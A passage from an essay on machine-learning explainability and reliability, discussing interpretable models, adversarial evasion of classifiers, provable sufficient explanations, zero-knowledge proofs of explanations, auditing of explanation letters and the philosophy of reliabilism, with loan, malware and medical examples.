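Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal records. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped her team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence for her view. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, so the comparison doesn't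 show that a simple learned model can match a complex one.

Results from elsewhere are mixed on whether simple models perform as well as complex ones. On the diabetes records that Bordt and colleagues used, a linear regression performed about as well as a random forest, a much more complex model. But after Nadeem and colleagues removed the accidental cues from their botnet data, their small decision tree did much worse than a boosted tree. A better algorithm or a slightly larger tree might have narrowed that gap, but a security team can't assume so.

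In 2022, Bordt and colleagues knew of no research on interpretable models in adversarial settings, though they expected such models to be harder to manipulate. Such research now exists, and it gives their expectation only partial support. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, prove that short rule lists are easy to attack. Suppose a malware detector's list begins with "pass the file if a known publisher has signed it", and each rule tests a single yes-or-no feature. An attacker who obtains such a signature can get any malicious file past the detector by changing that one feature, whatever the other rules are. If 30% of the test files are malicious and get past the opening "pass" rules, one change per file raises the error rate by at least 30 percentage points. When rules combine up to l features and the first rule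 with the opposite answer is in position I, the theorem allows the attacker

l + I − 1

changes per file, which is three if l and I are both 2.

The theorem concerns the number of changes, not whether anyone could make them. Forging a signature may be very hard, and an applicant can't delete a missed payment from a credit bureau's records. The theorem also doesn't show that a black box would do better, and Hsu and colleagues cite work that found wider neural networks more vulnerable. A readable list at least lets the security team see which features it has to make hard to fake. Rudin responds to worries about gaming by arguing that a well-designed system rewards real improvement, so that someone who raises her credit score has become more creditworthy. This may be true of credit, but an attacker can improve a malicious file's score while the file remains malicious.

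Hsu and colleagues suggest a defence that uses the many almost equally accurate models available for most problems. If an attacker defeats one decision tree, the organisation can switch to another that classifies cases differently. In their experiments, trees that differed more from the attacked tree tended to resist the attack better. But releasing many different trees made the training data easier to reconstruct. Switching trees would also change the rules for applicants who had planned around a published list.

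An organisation can also keep a readable model secret. Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, worry that companies will keep using black boxes if explaining a simple model's decisions reveals the model. Their method tells each refused applicant which rule applied to her, but adds other conditions she happens to meet. If the rule is to refuse anyone with an income below $5,000, the letter might cite an income below $5,000 and an age of 20 or less. They count this as faithful because the model refuses everyone who meets both conditions. But a 19-year-old could conclude that waiting until she is older would help, when the model would still refuse her if her income stayed below $5,000.

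Deep networks that developers call interpretable offer less protection than rule lists. Some image classifiers justify a decision by showing prototypes, training examples that resemble the new image. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes attacks that manipulate the prototypes or plant hidden triggers in the network. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) reports that, even without an attacker, the prototypes shown are usually not enough to guarantee the decision.

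If the bank publishes a short list, though, Mr. Smith can check its decision by working through the list with his own data. If his result differs from the bank's, either the bank had the wrong data or it didn't follow the list. He doesn't need an expert or access to the bank's computers. The bank, however, has to pay specialists to build the model and give up a trade secret. Rudin therefore discusses banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Under either rule, Mr. Smith still couldn't tell whether the list is any good, since he can't see from a debt limit of 40% whether people above it fail to repay.

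### Proving that some features were enough

When a model is too complex to read, a program can sometimes still prove something about it. A sufficient explanation, which specialists call an abductive explanation, names a set of features S that settles the decision whatever the other features are. If c(x) is the decision on Mr. Smith's application x, then

c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ that has the same values as x for the features in S

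Researchers usually also want S to be minimal, so that dropping any feature would break the guarantee. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) proposed this as a more principled alternative to heuristic methods like LIME.

Suppose the bank's model refuses everyone who lives in a high-risk postcode or has both a low income and high debts. Mr. Smith lives in a high-risk postcode and has a low income and high debts. The table shows what happens to the decision if some features are fixed at his values and the others can take any value.

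| Features kept at Mr. Smith's values | Could the decision change? |
|---|---|
| Postcode | No |
| Income and debts | No |
| Income only | Yes, with lower debts and another postcode |
| Debts only | Yes, with a higher income and another postcode |
| None | Yes |

The refusal therefore has two minimal sufficient explanations, one being his postcode alone and the other his income and debts together. A program can find one of them by fixing all three features, then releasing each in turn if the decision still can't change. If it starts with income and debts, it can release both, and it reports the postcode. If it starts with the postcode, it has to keep income and debts, and it reports those. The bank can choose the order, so it can obtain a mathematically proven explanation that doesn't mention the postcode.

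A regulator could prevent this by requiring the bank to list every minimal explanation, since the method can produce more than one. The regulator could also demand a counterfactual. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) describes a duality in which every sufficient explanation shares at least one feature with every set of features that someone could change to alter the decision. Because Mr. Smith's postcode is enough for a refusal, any truthful counterfactual that gets him the loan must include a different postcode, along with a higher income or lower debts. Requiring minimal explanations would also rule out the padding that Zhong and colleagues propose, because the applicant with an income below $5,000 would be refused at any age.

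Unlike an attribution, a sufficient explanation gives the malware analyst a limited guarantee about files she hasn't seen. Suppose a program proves that deleting backups and contacting an outside server are together enough for the detector to flag a file. The detector will then flag the file whatever else an attacker changes, so he has to alter or disguise at least one of those two features. The explanation doesn't show how hard that would be. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) finds such explanations using software that searches for adversarial examples, which are altered inputs that change a model's answer. If the software establishes that no change to the features allowed to vary can change the answer, the features held fixed are sufficient.

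The main obstacle is the amount of computation. With 20 yes-or-no features, three of them fixed, a computer can try all 2^17 = 131,072 combinations of the rest. With 100 features, there are more than 10^29 combinations, so programs have to analyze the model's structure instead, which is efficient for some simpler kinds of model. For neural networks, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that the problems such a program has to solve are NP-complete, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. A program that releases features one at a time has to solve a new problem for each feature, and in a picture every pixel is a feature.

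Researchers have made steady progress in scaling this approach to neural networks. In 2022, *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* still reported that it didn't scale to them in practice. A year later, *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* raised the limit from a few tens of ReLU units, the basic elements of many networks, to several hundred by considering only inputs within a set distance of the original. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* starts with a smaller, simplified version of the network. *FAME* (2026) reports the first explanations of a related kind for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on a standard collection of small pictures, a case where exact methods are intractable.

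Faster methods can give weaker guarantees. An explanation that holds only within a set distance doesn't cover an attacker who makes larger changes. Explanations from a simplified network are sufficient for the original, but they may include features that the original doesn't need, which would bring back the problem of padding. Mr. Smith still can't check any of this himself. He has only the bank's word that a proof exists, unless an examiner runs the program on the bank's model.

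### Proving that the bank followed its own procedure

Cryptography can give him a proof that he can check without seeing the model. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built a system that does this for LIME, in response to the criticisms by Bordt and colleagues. It relies on two tools. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: the bank publishes a string computed from its model's weights, which doesn't reveal the weights but ties the bank to them. A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly on secret data, without revealing the data. The system works as follows:

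1. The bank commits to its model and to the settings of the explanation method before it receives any applications.
2. Mr. Smith submits his application together with a random number.
3. The bank returns a decision, a LIME explanation, and a proof that it computed the explanation from the committed model with the agreed settings.
4. Mr. Smith's software checks the proof.

The random number prevents the bank from rerunning LIME until it likes the result. The bank has to commit to its own random number in advance, and the program combines the two numbers to choose the altered copies of the application. To save work, the proof only verifies that the bank's weighted sum is close enough to the best one, instead of repeating LIME's search for it.

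LIME works poorly for applicants far from the boundary between approval and refusal, because all the nearby copies get the same decision and LIME has no differences to explain. Yadav and colleagues therefore also tested BorderLIME, which moves away from the application in several directions until the decision changes, then explains the closest point it found. That point may describe someone quite unlike Mr. Smith. The table gives the average resource requirements of both methods for neural networks.

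| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to create the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check the proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Checking a proof takes little enough computation that an ordinary customer could do it with the right software. Creating the proofs could be a problem for the bank, because these networks had only two layers of 16 units, or roughly 500 to 700 adjustable numbers, and the server had 64 processors. Each proof has to cover the model's output for 300 altered copies of the application, so a much larger model could require an impractical amount of computation.

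If the bank had to answer Mr. Smith's queries under a scheme like this, it couldn't secretly use an altered copy of its model, because the copy wouldn't match the published commitment. But the bank still chooses what to commit to. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that it could train a biased model that produces innocent-looking explanations, and the proof would confirm that the bank had computed those explanations correctly. Preventing this would require a further proof about how the bank trained the model. A regulator would also have to choose the explanation method and its settings, or the bank could pick favourable ones before committing.

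A correctly computed explanation may also be uninformative. Günther and colleagues proved this for several common methods, and they conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for every case must be simple. If they are right, this kind of cryptography would be most useful for models that are simple but secret. For example, a bank could keep a short list of lending rules secret and still prove to each applicant that it had applied the same list to everyone.

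### Comparing explanations from outside

Applicants could also pool their letters, or give them to a charity that looks for inconsistencies. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many letters such an auditor would need. In their paper, a local explanation consists of a region around one person and a simple rule that is supposed to match the model's decisions there. If a letter says that the bank refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, the region is everyone with such debts and the rule is "refuse". The auditor sees people's data, decisions and explanations, but has no other access to the model. She wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that their rule disagrees with the model for more than a chosen share of the people in their region.

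To test Mr. Smith's explanation, she needs other people in his region. If the region covers a share λ of the population and she has n letters, she can expect to find about n × λ such people. The table shows how many letters she would need in order to expect ten, a number chosen only for illustration.

| Share of people the explanation covers | Letters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 1,000 |
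| 0.01% | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 10 million |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that she can't, in general, manage with fewer letters by combining weak evidence from many regions, even though she wants only an overall rate and not a verdict on Mr. Smith's letter. They construct models and explanations for which a few people per region give her no information about whether the explanations are good. In such cases, if she has fewer than roughly 1/λ letters, her estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. They also describe a method that works with a number of letters proportional to 1/λ, so auditing is feasible if the regions are large.

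Regions can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. In an artificial example, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three nested spheres in d dimensions and explain a point on the outer sphere with a linear rule. The rule is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers a share of the population no larger than

3^(1 − d)

With 20 features, this is less than one person in a billion. Real data about loan applicants don't form nested spheres, so real regions may be much larger. Anchors is a method that looks for large regions where the decision stays mostly the same. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think auditors could check its explanations if the data are tables with few features. Their theorems don't cover SHAP, because its numbers don't refer to any definite region.

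The padding that Zhong and colleagues propose would make an audit harder, because it adds conditions so that as few people as possible meet them all. If the condition "income below $5,000" covers 2% of applicants and the padded version covers 0.02%, the auditor needs about 100 times as many letters. Padding that protects the bank's secrets can therefore also keep an auditor from detecting that the bank lied.

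A lucky match between two applicants can still expose a false letter, but when the letter's region is small, the lack of a match is weak evidence that the letter is true. A true letter can also mislead. If the bank refuses everyone with a low income and high debts, a letter that gives Mr. Smith those reasons will pass any audit of this kind, but he won't learn that his postcode alone was enough to get him refused.

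Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that people without access to the model can't guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access. If she could query the model, small regions would be less of a problem, because she could invent applicants inside Mr. Smith's region instead of waiting for them to apply. She could also test the bank's decisions directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend.

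## Can a tested record of reliability justify use without an explanation?

An examiner who can test the bank's decisions directly may not need explanations at all. People rely on many things they can't explain, including their own eyesight. The main alternative to the argument for explanations is that people can justifiably believe a system's outputs if the system is usually right, even if nobody knows how it produces them.

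### The expert bird-watcher

*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Feldman. A novice and an expert bird-watcher see a bird land on a branch, and both correctly believe that it is a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert compares the bird with the many species she remembers. According to reliabilism, only the expert's belief is justified, because her method usually gives the right answer and guessing doesn't. She couldn't describe exactly how her mind made the match, and if pressed, she might only say that she is an expert.

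Unlike other theories of justification, reliabilism doesn't require the believer to cite anything in support of her belief, such as what she saw, how well the belief fits her other beliefs, or the word of an authority. Smart and colleagues argue that people who act on the outputs of opaque models are already reliabilists, knowingly or not, and that this is a respectable position. On this view, an analyst who believes a detector with a good record is like someone who believes the expert bird-watcher. If she wants an explanation only to assure herself that the output is correct, she is probably asking for the wrong thing.

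A method that is reliable in one place may fail in another. Dragonflies find water by the polarised light it reflects. Oil polarises light much more strongly than water does, so they often land in pools of oil and get stuck. Smart and colleagues use this example to show that a reliable process can still produce false beliefs, and they advise organisations to keep checking that a model suits the people it is used on. In an adversarial setting, someone may deliberately create the conditions in which a model fails.

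### What counts as evidence of reliability

In its standard form, reliabilism requires only that a process is in fact reliable. That doesn't help a security team choose between two detectors, because the team has to find out which one is reliable. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) addresses this problem with a version called computational reliabilism, designed for computer simulations, which involve far too many steps for a person to check. Under this version, researchers may believe a simulation's results without following those steps, but they must have reasons to think the simulation is reliable and reasons to trust the methods they used to judge it. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

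Durán and Formanek accept four sources of evidence for reliability. The first is verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which compares models built in different ways. In one of their examples, two simulations of an epidemic agreed closely on when infections would peak, although one followed individual Italians and the other modelled regions linked by travel. The regional model had 5% to 10% more of the population infected, so the comparison supports the timing better than the totals. The third source is the past successes and failures of the techniques used, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself.

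Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and groups the evidence into three types. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy and how well the system handles unfamiliar data. The second is how far the developers have built established scientific knowledge into the system. The third is scrutiny by other researchers, who debate the results and try to replicate them. None of these requires anyone to trace how the system reached a particular output.

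Durán's main example shows why accuracy isn't enough. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate "criminals" from "non-criminals" by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that, given one photograph from each group, it would score the "criminal" higher about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't just memorised its examples. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone is a criminal because of his face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing connected the network to what researchers know about them. He adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully.

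Durán also says that transparency is little help in this case, because pointing to the functions that produced an output doesn't justify believing it. But an explanation does seem able to justify rejecting an output. If a judge had learned from an explanation that the network relied on the distance between a suspect's eyes and the curve of his mouth, she would have had an excellent reason to ignore its output. Durán could reply that her objection relies on what she already knows about crime, which is the sort of evidence his theory requires. So in practice a reliabilist can use explanations too, as long as he doesn't treat them as essential or as the only evidence.

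A system's reliability can also vary from place to place. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, though Durán notes reports that many of the claims for it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched what local doctors thought best.

### The argument from medicine

Medicine gives reliabilists their best precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it works, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. But plausible explanations have led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because their theory of the disease implied that this would stop it from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people also expected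 large doses of beta-carotene to help prevent cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because high-risk participants who took it with a form of vitamin A developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than those who didn't.

If careful tests deserve more confidence than explanations in medicine, a hospital seems to have little reason to reject an accurate diagnostic model because nobody can explain it. Using a readable model that misses more tumours harms patients.

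Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, says that success on test data typically falls short of the justification that most scientific disciplines demand. He thinks opacity is a real problem when people treat a model's output as a finding or base a high-stakes decision on it, but harmless when the model only suggests where to look. In one of his cases, mathematicians trained a network to predict one property of knots from others. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% by chance, and they used it to find the three properties that mattered most for the prediction. They then formulated a conjecture, whose proof would not depend on the network. A lender cannot prove in this way that a rejected loan applicant would have defaulted.

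The medical precedent only partly answers Duede. A drug trial is also a record of past cases, but it measures what happens when doctors give the drug to some patients and not to others. An ordinary test of a learned model measures only whether its outputs match the labels on old cases. For example, a neural network that predicted the risk from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that made the score accurate. A trial of the model in use on patients could have revealed this, but only by harming some of them. A doctor who saw an explanation showing that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk would probably have objected before anyone was harmed.

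Drug trials also have an advantage over tests of a malware detector, because attackers can change malware to evade the detector, while a headache doesn't adapt to aspirin. Bacteria do evolve resistance to antibiotics, so doctors don't treat an old trial as permanent proof that an antibiotic works.

### Three hundred attempts

Suppose a detector catches 99% of malicious test files. An attacker produces variants of one malicious file, and each has a 1% chance of getting past the detector, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n variants gets through is

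1 − 0.99^n

| Variants tried | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The 99% figure is still correct after 300 attempts, but it applies to files that nobody chose to evade the detector. The attacker will keep the variant that works and send it to every machine he can reach. If the detector always gives the same answer for the same file, it will miss that variant every time until someone updates the detector. If the attacker has his own copy of the detector, he can make all 300 attempts in private, and the security team will see nothing unusual in its records.

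Real variants aren't independent. They share much of their code, so the detector may catch all of them for the same reason, which would make the attacker's task harder. But he can also learn from each failure, so his later attempts may be better. The 95% is an illustration, and a real attacker's chances could be much higher or lower.

The same arithmetic limits what testers can establish. If a detector misses 1% of malicious files, the chance that it catches all of 300 randomly chosen ones is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So when a detector catches all 300, testers can conclude, at the usual 95% confidence level, only that it misses less than 1%. If it misses just under 1%, an attacker with 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one file past it. To reduce that chance to 5%, the detector could miss only about 0.017% of files, and testers would have to see it catch about 17,500 in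 a row to establish that rate. Even then, the result would apply only if the attacker's files resembled the test files.

A record of reliability is stronger evidence in lending than in malware detection. Mr. Smith can't make 300 applications with 300 different credit histories, because a credit bureau holds the real one. Lenders also face organised fraud, and a criminal with many stolen identities is in much the same position as the malware author. But in an ordinary dispute about a refusal, the applicant can do little to defeat the model, and he has more reason to worry about whether the bank measured the model's reliability honestly.

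### Can an explanation restore the lost support?

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, thinks that reliability is too low a standard even without an attacker. In his view, people should trust an algorithm only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct, and knowledge requires more than a justified true belief. Someone who reads 8:14 from a stopped clock at 8:14 has a justified true belief but doesn't know the time.

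His main example is a detector that diagnoses Covid from chest X-rays. The hospital trains it on images of infected patients from one collection and uninfected patients from another. The detector partly learns to tell the collections apart, for instance by the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. Even if it were highly accurate, a correct diagnosis would depend partly on luck in how the patient was positioned.

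Vandenburgh uses a condition that philosophers call safety, which requires that a belief could not easily have been false. Let w be the actual situation, and let d(w, w′) measure how different another situation w′ is from it. The algorithm's output is safe if

the output is true in every w′ where d(w, w′) < ε and the algorithm gives the same output

where ε sets the limit of what counts as a similar situation. Comparing images pixel by pixel would be a poor way to measure d. Moving the patient a few centimetres changes a great many pixels, though it is a trivial difference. If a hacker replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of an infected patient's, the two images would match perfectly, though the situations would be very different. Vandenburgh doesn't offer an exact measure, so the condition guides judgement about a system without producing a score.

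Safety depends on where an organisation uses the system. A detector that mistakes SARS for Covid may do well where SARS is rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, even its correct diagnoses of Covid are unsafe, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead. Attackers can also make correct outputs unsafe. If enough of the inputs are fakes made to produce a certain output, nobody can know from that output alone that a particular input is genuine.

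Vandenburgh doesn't require a system to withstand every conceivable attack, since people can know things even though they too can be fooled. He asks whether an attack is likely enough to matter where the system is used, and notes that an organisation can also protect itself by controlling access to the system. He accepts that a stricter standard may be necessary where the organisation can't secure the inputs and its adversaries are sophisticated. Malware detection is such a case, because attackers write the inputs.

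He thinks explanations are useful mainly for deciding what to test. When researchers explained a Covid detector's outputs, the detector appeared to rely on irrelevant parts of the image. This led them to combine healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients, and the detector did worse on these images. The test, rather than the explanation, showed that the diagnoses were unsafe.

An explanation can also raise a false alarm. Vandenburgh imagines a model that has to say whether x is 0 or 1, and that also receives an irrelevant input y, which is 0 or 1 as well. The model calculates

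z = x + 0.3xy

and answers 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When x and y are both 1, an explanation could reasonably list y as a factor, because it raises z from 1 to 1.3. Yet the model never makes a mistake. If x is 0, z is 0, and if x is 1, z is at least 1, whatever y is.

An explanation can restore some of the support that a record of reliability loses under attack, if it leads to a test or a repair. The gain may be modest. Suppose an explanation exposes a weakness in the malware detector, and fixing it halves each variant's chance of getting through, to 0.5%. With 300 attempts, the attacker's chance of success falls from 95% to 78%. Limiting him to ten attempts would have cut it to 10% without any explanation, though this works only if he can't practise on a copy of the detector. Huang and Grote mention other writers who regard explanations as a sanity check and think that better data preparation,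 or software that recognises unfamiliar inputs, would deal with such failures more efficiently. An attacker would try to get past such software by making his file look familiar.

### Why a good record doesn't settle the moral question

Smart and colleagues defend reliabilism as an account of when people may believe a model's output, but they deny that it can justify using that output to keep someone in jail or refuse her a loan. Banks, hospitals and courts have rules that let people challenge such decisions and make somebody answerable for them. Smart and colleagues conclude that moral justification requires contestability and accountability, which a black box with a good record doesn't provide. A prisoner can't tell a risk model about circumstances that would change a judge's mind. Even an accurate prediction of how many people in a group of 10,000 will be arrested again doesn't explain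 why this prisoner should be one of them.

Suppose the bank's model decides correctly for 95% of its 10,000 applicants. Its record is a good reason to expect about 500 mistakes, but it gives those 500 people no way to find out that the model got their case wrong, and no one to complain to.

Smart and colleagues want organisations to build "robust human processes" around a model's outputs, as a moral "wrapper", rather than explain the model. Organisations would design and test these processes so that people can contest a decision and hold someone accountable for it. Smart and colleagues don't describe such a process in detail. For Aisha, whose debt ratio was wrong, it could mean a chance to check her record, an employee with the power to overrule the model, and a named manager who has to answer for the outcome.

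Their argument is convincing against anyone who thinks that accuracy alone makes a decision acceptable, but less so against black boxes in particular. The readable list that Rudin compared with COMPAS uses only age, sex and prior offences, so it couldn't take a prisoner's mitigating circumstances into account either. The prisoner needs an official who is able and willing to depart from the model's output, whether or not anybody can read the model.

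The appeals process also has to work. In experiments on AI advice, people often accepted wrong outputs, and if a loan officer upholds every refusal, Mr. Smith has no real appeal. The bank could test for this by adding 100 refusals that it knows to be wrong to the officers' work and counting how many they overturn. The moral argument would then rest partly on a record of reliability, but for the appeals process rather than the model. In security, the process also has to withstand attack, because an attacker can appeal against the blocking of a malicious file as easily as anyone else can appeal against the blocking of a harmless one.

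Relying on a test record also means assuming that the model predicts the right thing. For example, a hospital won't learn that health costs are a poor measure of need by doing more tests of how well a model predicts those costs.

### Are machines held to a stricter standard than people?

Many decision-makers explain themselves badly or not at all. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects their argument but sets it out clearly:

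1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.

Therefore, the concern is mistaken.

Emma Young (2022) reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, which gives some evidence that people wrongly believe they understand how other humans decide. The researchers think this is why people object more to unexplained algorithms than to unexplained human decisions. If they are right, this explains the double standard without justifying it. Huang and Grote describe more recent critics who argue that a right to explanation would demand much more transparency than service industries, public policy or even the best scientific practice now provide.

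The second premise is weaker. If loan officers are as opaque as the bank's model, Mr. Smith could reasonably ask for more explanation from both. Vredenburgh's right to explanation covers human officials as well as machines, so the charge of a double standard doesn't apply to it.

There are also reasons to ask more of machines than of people. When a self-driving car fails because of a technical fault, engineers need an account of its design, not the everyday sort of reason a human driver would give. The right to privacy also limits how far an employer may probe people's thoughts, but software has no such right.

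Adversarial settings add another reason to hold a model to a higher standard than a person. A bank with 200 loan officers has people with somewhat different blind spots, so a fraudster who learns how to deceive one of them may have to start again with the next. If he learns how to deceive the bank's model, he can do it at every branch. This mainly justifies a higher standard of testing, because an explanation as good as a loan officer's would not remove the weakness that every branch shares.

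### Who ran the tests?

Test results, like explanations, can come from interested parties. The company that sells a detector usually chooses the test files, the measure of success and the version it reports on. Suppose it has 20 versions that each really catch 99% of malicious files, and it tests them all on the same 1,000 malicious files. If their mistakes are independent, there is about a three in four chance that at least one version misses five files or fewer. The company can then truthfully advertise that this version caught at least 99.5% in testing. The bank selected in the same way when it chose the most convenient of 180 explanations for refusing Mr. Smith.

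A customer can expose the trick by testing the chosen version on new files that the company has never seen. Its score will probably drop back to about 99%. Test results are easier to check than explanations because an independent tester can compare the detector's output with the correct answer, which is that a file is either malicious or not. The bank's explanation can't be checked this way because there is no single correct explanation. Test results have less of an advantage in lending, because a lender doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and it can advertise its accuracy without mentioning this gap.

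Huang and Grote describe a division of labour in which experts produce the evidence of reliability and the public is entitled to assurance that it exists and meets proper standards. This protects Mr. Smith only if the experts don't depend on the bank for their data or their next contract. A security team needs its testers to try to defeat the detector as an attacker would, and to try again whenever the detector or the attackers' methods change.
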